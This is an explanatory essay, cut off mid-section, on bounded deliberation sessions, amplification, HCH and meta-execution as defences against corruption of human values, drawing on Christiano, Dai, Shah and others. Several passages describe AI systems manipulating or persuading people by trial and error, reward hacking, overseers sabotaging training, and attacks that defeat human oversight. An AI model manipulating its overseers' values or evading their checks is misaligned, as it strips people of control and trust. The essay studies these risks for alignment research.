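# Short, bounded deliberation sessions as a protection against the corruption of human values

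## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to prevent?

Short, bounded deliberation sessions are a proposed safeguard for human moral judgment. An organiser divides a hard question into small pieces, gives each piece to a different person for a short time, and combines the answers, rather than having one person study the whole question for years. The hope is that no participant will think for long enough, or see enough of the question, to be persuaded by a manipulative argument or to gradually adopt values they would once have rejected. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, contributed the method of dividing and recombining questions. Much of the worry behind the proposal comes from Wei Dai, a close critic of that method, who argued that human judgment fails in some of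 the same ways AI systems do.

Suppose that a panel must make an irreversible decision about whether humanity should send ships to settle other stars. The panel could appoint one scholar to study the matter for ten years, or roughly 20,000 working hours. For the same amount of labour, it could hire 20,000 people for an hour each and give each person a fragment of the problem. The scholar can notice in the seventh year that a point of ethics depends on an economic mistake made in the second, and can go back and correct it. But the scholar can also fall under the influence of a persuasive correspondent, or grow so attached to a theory that its worst implications begin to look reasonable. If the scholar returns with strange convictions, the panel will have trouble telling whether they come from insight or from damage to the scholar's judgment. A person who spends one hour on one fragment has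 little opportunity to develop that kind of insight or suffer that kind of damage.

### The long reflection

The choice between these arrangements matters most to people who hope that humanity will one day spend a very long time thinking about its values. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord call such a period the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself secure from catastrophe, then work out what is of value before doing anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea. In one interview quoted there, MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another the period lasts perhaps a million years. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Ord's figure of centuries or more. MacAskill argues from past moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, but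 he still thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well. People today probably make mistakes of similar size, and a civilisation that spread to the stars now would take those mistakes with it. MacAskill adds that 10,000 years of thought, compared with a future of billions of years, is like a few minutes spent choosing a career.

All this assumes that more thought tends to improve values, but it may also corrupt them. A longer inquiry exposes people to more arguments, including unsound and dishonest ones, and one generation's mistaken conclusion can become a premise for the next. The setting MacAskill describes in the interviews that MichaelA quotes could add to the danger. AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while humans keep the final judgment. That judgment protects very little if the systems are much better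 at persuading people than people are at checking their arguments. Agreement would not prove that the process had gone well, either. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, but people can also converge because they have all heard the same bad argument.

### Corruption, drift and learning

Value corruption is a change in someone's values, caused by manipulation, error or pressure, that they would reject if they understood how it came about. Value drift is gradual change in values over time, whether or not anyone intends it. If a visitor talks a scholar into fanaticism in one evening, the scholar's values have been corrupted but have not drifted. If a scholar cares a little less about animals every year because nobody at the institute ever mentions them, the scholar's values have drifted. They have also been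 corrupted if the scholar would reject the change on understanding how it happened. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list of ways in which AI could lead to disaster, makes a similar distinction. It places value drift among the errors that arise as AI systems modify themselves, and value corruption among forms of manipulation and attack.

Ordinary learning changes values too. Someone who stops eating meat after visiting a slaughterhouse has new values, and will usually endorse the change when fully aware of how it came about.

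People dispute where learning ends and corruption begins, and the definition of corruption does not settle the matter. It depends on what a person would say if they understood the change, but their answer may differ before and after it. A slaveholder in Aristotle's Athens might have regarded becoming an abolitionist as corruption, but once converted he would have called it learning. Approval after the change does not settle the question either, because a skilled manipulator leaves the victim content with how they were persuaded.

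The essay *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) approaches the difficulty through endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion if she expects that she would adopt it on learning it. People do not endorse all of their own future opinions, with good reason, since they reason badly when drunk or exhausted; a contract signed while drunk may be unenforceable. The essay argues against looking for the process of thought that wins the most endorsement, because that process would probably exploit a flaw in how people decide what to endorse. It then lists dozens of marks of good reasoning, such as valid logic, the absence of a motive to reach a particular conclusion, and conclusions that survive serious attempts to refute them, and it works on the assumption that no short theory will capture them all. In the discussion below the essay, one reader objects that people hold conflicting notions of legitimate reasoning,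 which would lead them to different final values. Another proposes that reasoning becomes more legitimate the more of it there is, which would give the ten-year scholar a large initial advantage over anyone with an hour.

Short sessions are attractive partly because they do not require anyone to resolve this dispute. The organiser does not need to sort good influences from bad ones, since the limits shut out both. The drawback is that a one-hour limit also excludes an enlightening argument that takes ten hours.

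### How small pieces could add up to an answer

The method for getting a large answer from small sessions is amplification, which means combining many copies or calls of a limited reasoner into a system more capable than any one of them. In the settlement ships case, Anna, the person at the top of the tree, might spend her hour receiving the panel's question, writing three subquestions, and sending each to someone else.

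- **Should the first settlement ships leave this century?**
  - Could people on Earth restrain a settlement after launch? *No.*
  - What would humanity lose by waiting a thousand years? *Very little.*
  - Do people now agree on what the settlements are for? *No, they disagree deeply.*

Anna reads the three answers and combines them into one: the ships should wait, because the choice is permanent, waiting would lose little, and the purpose is still unsettled. She has not seen the reasoning behind any of the answers. The helper asked about waiting may have divided that question too, asking one person how much of space would become unreachable in a thousand years and another which dangers on Earth would last longer if the ships waited. If everyone asks three subquestions and the tree of questions has ten levels below Anna, it contains 88,573 sessions.

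Running so many sessions for every question would be infeasible, so distillation trains a fast model to imitate the slow amplified system, which allows the process to be repeated. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the procedure formally. A human expert *H* works with several copies of an AI model *X*, and the combination is called Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*). Given a question *Q*, the human poses subquestions *Q*₁ to *Q*ₖ one after another, receives the model's answers *A*₁ to *A*ₖ, and then writes an answer *A* to *Q*. The model trains on the resulting pairs of *Q* and *A*, and the improved model becomes the assistant in the next round.

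At the start *X* answers at random, so the human does all the useful work. The model soon learns to copy the answers that the human can give unaided. The human can then use the model's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer these in turn. Each round adds only one level of division, but the levels accumulate, and if all goes well the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of *H*. However, Christiano and colleagues note that training discards the tree and that the finished model may treat a problem as a whole instead of dividing it as the team would. Any protection that comes from using small pieces must therefore take effect while the humans are producing the training examples.

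This procedure approximates an ideal called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first posted in 2016) defines it through a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh thus consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", which connects it to moral reflection. If HCH does capture this judgment, the tree of copies yields what Hugh would conclude after a great deal of thought, although no single Hugh in the tree has thought for long.

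The definition has gaps. If every Hugh merely forwards the question, no one ever answers it, so Hugh must answer what he can and divide only the rest. And if questions can lead back to themselves, more than one pattern of answers fits the definition. For example, a reader of the post described a "universal answer" that brainwashes whichever Hugh receives it into giving the same answer again, which would be consistent at every level. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique in such cases and replied that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. Values could therefore be corrupted even in the idealised version.

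Christiano asks that the people in the tree be corrigible, not that they hold the right values from the outset. *Corrigibility* (Christiano 2017) uses the word broadly, for a reasoner that cooperates with the person it serves by being honest, helping, and accepting correction. AI research often uses it more narrowly, for behaviour such as respecting an off-switch. Anna's helper is corrigible if he honestly reports how much would be lost by waiting and says what he is unsure about. A helper who skews the figures because he believes that settling the stars is a sacred duty is not corrigible.

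Christiano settles for this weaker demand because corrigibility might repair itself. An assistant that slightly misunderstands Anna's wishes still knows that she would want the misunderstanding corrected, and will help her correct it. The system's values may drift as it grows, but as long as it stays corrigible, it will keep trying to notice and correct the drift. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. He grants that the argument is informal. It also has an obvious weak point, because an influence strong enough to end a participant's cooperation also removes the disposition that was supposed to repair the damage. Christiano's response to that danger is security amplification, the attempt to make a group harder to attack than any of its members.

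### Limits on time, view and memory

A session is one bounded stretch of deliberation by one person. An organiser can bound it by limiting how long the person thinks, how much of the question they see, or what they remember from earlier sessions. Discussions of the proposal often fail to distinguish these limits.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) separated limits on time from limits on view by describing two kinds of overseer, the human whose judgments an amplified system is built from. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and may read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can take in only inputs from a small fixed set, for both the original question and the answers to subquestions, and must pass along anything else unread. Saunders calculates that a set of 100 million inputs would cover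 arbitrary two-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. An overseer who sees only two words would not encounter a long argument even if given a year, whereas a day of free reading is long enough to read an entire manifesto.

On Saunders's reading, Christiano expected high-bandwidth overseers to be too easy to attack once the system grew large. A misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might corrupt one copy, which could then pass the attack to others, and every additional copy raises the chance that one of them will be corrupted. Christiano's main remedy was to restrict how much each overseer could see. An hour-long session in which the participant may read anything is therefore a much weaker protection than the design he had in mind, though it is much closer to what most people would picture by "short sessions".

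Limits on memory are easy to overlook because they are built into the theory. Each consultation in HCH goes to a fresh Hugh, and Christiano and colleagues send each subquestion to an independent copy of the model. Saunders points out that a low-bandwidth overseer could even be replaced with a lookup table that lists a response to every permitted input, and such a table has no memory. But a real person who works on the settlement question for an hour every day is in effect doing one long study, and any change to their values on Monday carries over to Tuesday. The panel can come close to a memory limit only by using each person once, and even then participants remember what anyone told them the night before. A memory limit mainly guards against drift between sessions, while a time limit guards against drift within a session, because fatigue and growing attachment take hours to have an effect.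 Neither does much against a single powerful argument that fits inside the hour. To guard against that, the panel would have to restrict what people see.

### From training AI to moral reflection

Christiano designed amplification to train AI systems on tasks that are too big for a human to perform or judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. On these tasks, nobody can tell a model in training whether it has done well. Amplification builds that assessment from answers to smaller questions. The human's values affect the result, because the human's way of combining those answers is the only standard for a good answer, and it usually involves value judgments as well as facts. But Christiano and colleagues did not set out to protect those values.

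The paper's experiments involved no human deliberation. A hand-coded algorithm divided the questions in place of a human, and the model learned five computational tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. The result supports the claim that distillation can be stable and efficient once good decompositions exist. According to the paper, the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can produce such decompositions for interesting real-world tasks.

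Using the method for moral reflection therefore extends it and changes what counts as failure. In training, corruption is dangerous because the overseer stops cooperating; Saunders describes an overseer who tries to sabotage the system. In moral reflection, corrigibility does not directly protect against corruption, because a participant could remain honest, helpful and open to correction throughout and still come away with values they would reject if they understood what had changed them.

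The extension also replaces identical copies of one person with different people. Every answer in HCH comes from a copy of Hugh, so when one copy reports that a plan would do "serious harm", the copy who reads the report knows what he would have meant by those words. Anna cannot assume this about her three helpers, who are strangers. They may differ over what counts as a loss or an agreement, and their short answers will not show it.

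## Why would human deliberators count as insecure?

Even if Anna and her three helpers used every word in the same way and wanted only to help, each of them would count as a weak point under the proposal. Dai gave the main argument for this in two short posts in December 2018. Researchers already knew that the AI systems they trained could fail badly on unfamiliar or misleading inputs. Dai asked why anyone would expect people, whose values also came from limited experience, to do better.

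### From machine failures to human ones

The argument begins with two weaknesses of machine learning systems. The first is that they often behave badly under conditions different from those they were trained in, a problem called distributional shift. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a wiki entry on Dai's idea, gives the example of a cleaning robot trained in a factory that may behave dangerously in an office. The second is that they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Changes to a photograph that no person would notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Almost three years after Dai's posts, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) still listed resilience to adversaries and unusual situations among the field's open problems.

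Dai's next premise is that human values came about in a similar way. Evolution and upbringing formed them in a narrow range of situations and tested them on little else. Dai sees a person as a kind of machine intelligence, built partly from modules that resemble learned systems and "designed" with little foresight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, defines accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. If evolution is a poor designer, people can have accidents of the same kind.

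Dai concludes that human values probably fail in similar ways, and calls such failures human safety problems. A table on Issawiki, which its author labels speculative, pairs some AI problems with human ones. It pairs distributional shift with evolutionary mismatch, where an instinct that once served people well misfires in modern surroundings. It pairs reward hacking, where an AI system collects its reward without doing the intended task, with drug addiction.

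An argument from analogy can make its conclusion likely but cannot establish it. Dai said only that there seems to be no reason to expect human values to be different, and someone might still supply one. A reader could also accept the analogy but doubt that the weakness matters much. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes this point about image models, which fall for adversarial examples that would not fool a person but may still be reliable enough. A classifier that a determined attacker can fool may still sort millions of ordinary photographs correctly. That is reassuring only as long as conditions stay ordinary and nobody is attacking. The panel deciding about settlement ships can't count on either condition, because nobody has faced the question before and many groups would have a stake in the answer.

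### Corruption without an enemy

Dai's first worry is about AI systems that sincerely try to help. They could give people so much power, so quickly, that people's moral development could not keep up. They could invent pleasures that parts of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do in a weaker form. They could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because someone asked for help with a moral question. An assistant that tries out thousands of proposals on a person and keeps the ones the person likes best is in effect searching for adversarial examples, and some of the proposals it keeps will exploit a flaw in the person's judgment.

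Dai grants that people would invent new addictions without AI, but sees an added danger that AI may speed up technology more than it speeds up the understanding needed to handle it. Dai compares this to the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of computational problems. The lower levels include puzzles whose solutions are quick to check. The higher levels include questions such as whether a player has a winning plan in a short game, where checking a plan means considering every reply the opponent could make. Dai suspects that several approaches to alignment would speed up intellectual work that resembles the lower levels, and that philosophy lies higher in the hierarchy or outside it altogether.

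Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who discussed these posts at length with Dai, was more hopeful. He suggested that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has disrupted human values. He then pointed out the flaw in his own argument. If his ancestors' values had been corrupted, he would have inherited the result and would not see it as corruption.

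One of Dai's examples shows how quickly a person can face unfamiliar moral questions. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether saving it first would help, even if they never intend to resume. It may also matter whether a player who cannot save the game could recreate the creatures exactly from a random seed, or whether the same creatures live in many other copies across the galaxy or in a second copy on the same computer. The player may also owe them more than survival, such as protection from suffering or happier lives than they would naturally have.

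Human instincts about killing formed around beings who die once and cannot be restored from a file. Dai notes that leaving the game running is not a safe default either, because if shutting it down is permissible, the game may be using resources that could do more good elsewhere. The example is awkward for short sessions because the whole puzzle is brief enough to present in one. It is as unfamiliar to a participant with one hour as to a scholar with ten years, and the participant has less time to relate it to familiar cases. Dividing the question would help only if the parts were more familiar than the whole.

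### Why attack may be easier than defence

Dai's second worry is deliberate corruption. In a world with many AI systems serving different owners, each owner has an incentive to shift other people's values in ways that benefit the owner, even when the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai argues that the attacker has the easier task. The attacker can check whether manipulation worked by seeing whether the target has accepted the new values or started acting in the attacker's favour, and an AI system can learn from that signal by trial and error. The defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to write a test for that.

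*What failure looks like* draws the same contrast using an election. A system can use trial and error to find what will get Bob to vote for Alice, and the result is easy to measure. Trial and error isn't enough to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because that requires understanding what makes help good. In the essay, Christiano thanks Dai for crisply stating the point as the difference between persuading someone and helping them figure out what is true. Christiano has also agreed with Dai that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values.

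One defence would be to cut off all outside contact, including contact with other people, who might be passing on an AI system's message. Dai thinks this isolation would badly harm a person's own moral development. A short session with restricted reading is a partial quarantine, and any influence it lets in may still be harmful.

Dai adds that the contest favours people with simple values. Someone certain that the universe should contain as much technology as possible can tell an AI system to block every message that might change their mind. This defence is not open to people who are morally uncertain, because they may need to hear some of those messages.

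Shah questioned why value corruption deserved special attention, since competing AI systems could do harm in many other ways, including through an arms race. Dai answered that AI systems might become very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging, which could prevent most such conflicts. But the terms of any merger would reflect each side's prior power, and the contest over values would already have favoured simple and certain values. In *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Shah called this reply plausible, though he was not confident either way. The claim that attack has the advantage rests on reasoning about what is easy to measure. Persuasion experiments can test parts of it, but they rarely have an agreed measure of whether someone's values improved.

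### Occasional bugs or a small safe region

Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, and asked what the comparison with machine learning added to that. Dai replied that it had changed the estimate of how common those inputs are. In the older picture, people are like software with bugs, in that they generally judge well and go wrong in rare cases. In the newer picture, people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs, which has hard-to-define edges and is surrounded by inputs that make them behave badly.

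From the inside, human judgment that has a handful of bugs can look the same as judgment that works only in familiar situations. Suppose that moral situations vary in 50 independent ways, such as how many people a choice affects or whether death is permanent, and that human judgment works only when every feature falls within the familiar 90 percent of its range. Changing one feature at random would usually do no harm, but a situation with all 50 features chosen at random would fall inside the safe region only about once in 200 times. People who spend their lives within that region would see few failures and might reasonably conclude that they had a handful of bugs. The numbers are invented, and no one has measured the region for real human values, but the example shows that a good record in ordinary life is weak evidence about judgment in very unusual situations.

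If failures are rare and scattered, 20,000 participants will mostly fail on different fragments, and the sound answers can outweigh the bad ones. If the whole question lies outside the safe region, the participants may all fail together, and adding more people will not help.

Christiano mainly objected to the usefulness of the analogy, because he thought both the detailed problem and the available remedies are quite different for people than for machine-learning systems with security flaws. For example, an engineer can retrain a classifier on the pictures that fooled it but can't rebuild a person's values that way. He also distinguished two roles that humans play in amplification. In one, they are overseers who supply the judgments from which an AI system learns to reason cooperatively. He wanted to train the overseers and to use them in ways that tolerate their remaining weaknesses, since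 most of these cannot be removed. Short, restricted sessions are one way to tolerate those weaknesses.

The other role is the user, whose wishes the finished system serves. No trained supervisor can stand in for the user, because the aim is to find out what the user really wants. Christiano suggested several protections for users, which were studying which pressures corrupt values, building AI systems that are better at helping people clarify what they want, choosing safer default settings for technologies that might manipulate, and giving very wise people more influence. He did not include short sessions in this list. Using them for humanity's moral reflection would therefore mean applying a remedy meant for overseers to the people whose values are at stake.

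Dai replied that even if the remedies differ, the analogy justifies much greater distrust of human judgment and a higher estimate of how hard the problem is. Dai also complained that some designs for safe AI rely on the unstated assumption that the humans in them are safe, and that their designers had not responded when this was pointed out. Dai made clear that Christiano was not one of those designers. The two agreed that some inputs are dangerous to people, but disagreed about how much of their limited time alignment researchers should spend on the problem.

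### Intuition and reasoning as checks on each other

Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and can often tell what they do and do not know. He expected quick moral intuitions to go horribly wrong outside present-day environments, but he saw no clear reason to expect the same of careful reasoning, since people who reason carefully should notice when something is trying to fool them. People also use explicit reasoning successfully in settings far from those in which their ancestors evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures very similar to their training images.

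Dai answered that an extremely persuasive but wrong argument can itself be an adversarial example. Shah agreed, on balance, that such arguments probably exist. Dai also allowed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But Dai thought it could still be wrong very often in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only a few people who are unusually good at it would ever reach those judgments. This counts against short sessions, because if reasoning becomes reliable only after a long time, a one-hour limit stops people while they are still likely to be wrong.

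Another commenter argued, contrary to Shah, that reflection is the danger and instinct the safeguard. A grand theory of society may imply that killing a class of people would bring about a golden age, and a gut feeling that this is wrong may be all that stops the theorist. Dai responded with the example of the evolved creatures, where gut feelings aren't based on relevant experience, but then settled on the intermediate position that intuition and reasoning can each act as a safety check on the other, and that a person feels confused when the two conflict.

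The check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as happens when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. It also fails when strong confidence in one overrides the other. Even when it works, a person who is confused about their own values may not know what would be safe to do next. Dai thinks the check often protects people from manipulation by other people, but suggests Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible failures. Dai does not expect it to protect people from an AI system that searches much harder for ways to get past it.

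Short sessions could weaken this check even when no one is attacking. Shah notes in the newsletter that amplification relies on explicit human reasoning rather than intuition. If an organiser divides the theorist's plan into questions about harvests, transport and population, a helper who estimates the number of trains may never learn what the trains are for, and so may never have a gut reaction to the killing. The check then works only if someone higher in the tree sees enough of the plan to be horrified by it.

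Shah hoped that careful training could fix these problems in the people who supervise AI systems. Dai asked how anyone could train a person to withstand an AI system's deliberate attempt to corrupt their values. Dai also suggested placing idealized humans in a safe environment, to try to keep such attempts from reaching them at all.

### Can values be wrong about themselves?

An image classifier that calls a cat a dog is wrong because the picture shows a cat. One commenter asked what the equivalent error could be for values. If a person's values are the standard for judging outcomes, there seems to be no other standard by which those values could be wrong. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that anyone later persuaded to prefer one would have changed their beliefs about the facts rather than their values.

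Dai had no formal answer, but thought that if a value system gives essentially random answers in unfamiliar situations, those answers should not be treated as the person's real values. Values about familiar situations learned in childhood, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the person's brain, and Dai considers random extrapolations closer to the cosmic ray case. Dai partly conceded the point about indifference. Perhaps values apply to a person's mental picture of the world and not directly to the world, so that in a sufficiently alien situation the picture breaks down before the values can apply. That would open another route for attack. Dai suggests that many ineffective charities may work like adversarial examples against the part of the brain that estimates how much good a donation does.

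The worry about corruption applies whether or not morality is objective, because the standard is the person's own informed response to the change. But the commenter's question shows how much depends on that response, which also comes from a mind that may be outside its safe region.

A different commenter argued that the problem is hopeless if people can never recognise the situations in which their values fail, and that if they can, their complete values were never vulnerable. But people often recognise a failure late, or with help. A former cult member, for example, can describe in detail the manipulation that worked on them for years. Late recognition is a problem for a decision such as launching settlement ships, because people may not recognise the failure until after the launch.

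### Time to think, or people who think better

Dai returned to these problems in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025), a list of risks that Dai had tried to make easier for others to see. It names distributional shift as one source of human safety problems, alongside others such as people's desire for status. Under distributional shift, it includes manipulation of humans by AI, whether or not anyone intends it, and power granted by AI, for instance over future space colonies or vast virtual worlds. Such power might corrupt people's values or reveal the values they already had. It could reveal bad values if, as a remark that Issawiki quotes suggests, human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with others of similar power and breaks down once someone no longer needs them. If power only reveals bad values, a safeguard against corruption will preserve those values.

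In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post of 24 July, Dai (2026) argues against assuming that people mainly need more time to think. Dai objects that the name "long reflection" suggests this, as though humanity could do enough thinking, or have aligned AI systems do it, and then safely build whatever it liked. The post lists eight human flaws. Humans lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and badly overrate their competence at both. Much of their morality works as a status game, and the desire for power and rank drives them more than they admit. They are easy to manipulate, and can also go astray on their own. They do not understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to improve at it, and they underestimate how flawed they are, which makes them too ready to trust partial solutions.

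A short session clearly addresses only the flaw about manipulation and going astray. Someone who lacks a workable moral framework will still lack one after an hour, and 20,000 people who overrate their philosophical ability will still overrate it if they work separately. Dai does not recommend less thinking, however. Dai hopes that humans have made progress on these flaws over a very long period, for reasons nobody fully understands, and that they can continue if nobody gains the power to derail the process permanently.

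In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He was not sure what it would mean, precisely, to say that humans are bad at philosophy, but he agreed that human abilities would need to improve before any major irreversible decision. His optimism comes from about three thousand years of moral progress, much of it made when very few people were free to think about such questions. He argued that a long enough process should succeed if the traps were removed. Dai doubted that anyone could remove them first, because human flaws could send the process permanently off course or lead people to end it early out of shared overconfidence. Ord expected most traps to take effect slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

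Others disputed the evidence both men rely on. One reader attributed moral progress to changed incentives, arguing that machines had made slavery less useful and publicity had made visible kindness more rewarding. If that is right, progress could stop or reverse when the incentives change. Another reader rejected several of the flaws on Dai's list, arguing that morality is a set of rules that helped groups survive, so people aren't shown to be incompetent by the fact that no general theory fits it. This reader thought the real bottleneck was large-scale coordination, which Dai had deliberately left off the list.

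Another commenter warned that the result of reflection depends on the path it takes. The order in which someone reads world history and Western philosophy affects how they understand both, and slightly different versions of the same process could end in fierce disagreement. The commenter credited much of humanity's moral progress to a large network of people with different blind spots who point out one another's errors. Short sessions would still involve many people and could preserve the variety of blind spots. But Anna's helpers never speak to one another, so any correction has to happen through the answers they send up the tree.

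## How could dividing a question make a group harder to corrupt than its members?

If Anna asks several people the same question and most of them answer well, she can correct a bad answer without meeting the person who wrote it. Suppose she asks ten helpers what humanity would lose by waiting a thousand years, and one of them, in a strange mood, replies that waiting would doom the species. The other nine would outvote him. But if the question came with a dishonest essay that would convince anyone who read it, ten copies of the same helper would all read it and vote for its conclusion.

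Christiano treats reliability and security as separate problems. Reliability amplification combines reasoners so that rare, independent failures cancel out, which voting can achieve. Security amplification combines them into a group that is harder to attack than any one member, where an attack is an input that reliably makes a reasoner stop cooperating or judge badly. To achieve this, Christiano proposes dividing the input so that no member reads all of it.

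### Outvoting random failures

Christiano's example of a random failure is a person who, on one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. One such person poses little danger, but a large tree contains many of them. If each of the 88,573 sessions in Anna's tree has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong this way, the chance that at least one will is about 8.5 percent, and one bad answer can spoil every answer above it. Dividing a question therefore makes a group less reliable than its members unless something compensates for this added risk.

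His remedy is to put three people in each position. They talk, each proposes an answer, and each votes for every proposal they approve of. The organiser then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If ε is the chance that one person fails, and failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail is about 3ε². When ε is one in a million, that is three in a trillion, and the chance of any failure in Anna's tree falls from 8.5 percent to about one in four million.

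That is the best case, in which two sound participants always recognise each other's proposals as sound. Christiano describes a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each person picks an answer at random. If the people with good answers cannot agree among themselves, they can't single out the bad answer either, and the group still chooses it 1 percent of the time. The method also needs participants of roughly equal ability, since one malicious participant who is much cleverer than the other two may persuade them. Criticising each other's proposals also takes time, which leaves less of a one-hour session for the question itself.

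Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes reliability amplification as a way to make a group that is almost always right out of people who are each right, say, 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a majority of eleven about 99 percent. But if an essay has an independent 80 percent chance of misleading each reader, it misleads a majority of eleven about 99 percent of the time, so voting makes the group easier to fool than one person.

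Anna's real helpers are strangers, not copies, so an essay that convinces one may not convince another. This variety helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Software engineers found that when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, one program was more likely than usual to fail where another had failed, so multiplying their failure rates underestimated how often both would fail. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same issue about layers of AI safety techniques, which protect much less if they tend to fail together. Anna's helpers share evolved instincts and perhaps schooling, which a skilled attacker would target.

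### Security as the difficulty of finding a bad input

Christiano measures a reasoner's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the reasoner behave badly, which roughly means failing to do even approximately what is wanted. He prefers this to measuring the share of inputs that cause bad behavior, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. A person who could be corrupted by only one sentence in a trillion is still insecure if that sentence is printed in a well-known book.

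Each round of amplification has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find an argument that works on a single person. If each round adds a day, the attacker needs only eleven days after ten rounds. If each round doubles the work, the attacker needs almost three years, and if each round multiplies it by ten, about 27 million years. Adding a fixed amount is also inefficient for the defender. In Christiano's setting, the original reasoner responds in a second and the amplified one may take a day, which is 86,400 times as long. Distillation brings the response time back down before the next round, but the defender still does a lot of work to delay the attacker by one more day.

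The procedure also needs people who are already fairly secure. Christiano thinks amplification probably couldn't rescue people who often failed on random inputs. He believes people meet this standard, because a human judge can be set up so that other humans can't reliably exploit the judge. Dai pictures human judgment as a small safe region surrounded by inputs that mislead it. If he is right, people may not be secure enough for questions as unfamiliar as the settlement ships. An AI system that searches for weaknesses may also be able to exploit a judge whom human attackers can't.

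### Meta-execution

Christiano proposes raising security through meta-execution, in which each person handles only small parts of the input and of the reasoning. The basic unit is a message, a piece of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to people who can answer questions. A pointer works like a numbered, sealed envelope. Someone can pass it along, or ask another person about its contents, without opening it.

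Suppose a stranger sends the panel a 40-page letter arguing that the ships must leave this year. Anna receives the message "What should the panel conclude about [question], given [letter]?", in which both items in brackets are pointers. She can do four things:

- open a pointer and read that message, which may contain further pointers;
- bring in a new helper;
- send a helper a message, with or without pointers in it, and read the reply;
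- write her own reply, which ends her part.

Anna leaves the letter sealed and asks a helper, "What does [letter] argue?" The helper asks others about its sections, and they ask others about paragraphs, until people are reading single sentences or words. Anna eventually receives a reply such as "It argues that [claim 3] follows from [claim 1] and [claim 2]." She can ask one person whether the first claim is true and another whether the conclusion follows. They can divide those questions in turn, so she may be able to judge the letter without reading any of it.

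Christiano worked through a smaller example in the discussion below *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai 2018). Dai had asked how such a group would work out the meaning of a subtly ambiguous 20-word sentence about undisciplined children. The person at the top receives a pointer to the list of words and considers each of the 19 places where the list can be cut in two. For each cut, they ask for the plausible meanings of each part, then ask which pairs of meanings combine into something a speaker might plausibly intend. Helpers cut the parts again in the same way. Christiano expected this to produce the obvious reading, but he thought the group might have to search a very large database of usage or examine meanings close to the obvious one to find the other reading.

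The process stays finite because the first person gets a fixed budget of operations, a billion in Christiano's example. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and anyone who asks a question must give the helper part of their remaining budget. A helper who runs out has to reply immediately, though the reply can be a request for more. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a similar limit, a fixed number of calls that the whole tree shares, and treats HCH as the case with no limit.

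Meta-execution also limits what helpers remember. When Anna sends a helper a question, she creates a second version of the helper who remembers the exchange, while the original stays unchanged. She can then choose which version to ask next. This is possible only if the helpers are software.

Christiano expects this arrangement to make attacks harder because what each person sees depends both on the original input and on how other people have processed it. The stranger controls only the letter, while the helpers choose how to describe it and try not to pass on anything that might mislead the next person. A stranger who could once corrupt Anna with a persuasive essay must now write one that leads honest, wary people to write something that will corrupt her. Some attacks might still work, such as an argument that remains convincing when summarized.

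Christiano spent part of one summer trying out meta-execution in a programming project, which made him considerably more optimistic about these ideas. But he said it was an open question whether meta-execution could work at all, and warned that even if it did, any improvement in security would be hard to detect. He later added that meta-execution cannot work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

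### The argument from complexity

Christiano's more formal argument assumes that every question has a measurable complexity. Let *k*<sub>A</sub> be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and *k*<sub>0</sub> the complexity of the foundational questions, which are too simple to divide further. People can split every question more complex than *k*<sub>0</sub> into strictly simpler ones. The scheme needs *k*<sub>A</sub> > *k*<sub>0</sub> so that people can keep dividing until no question is complex enough to be an attack.

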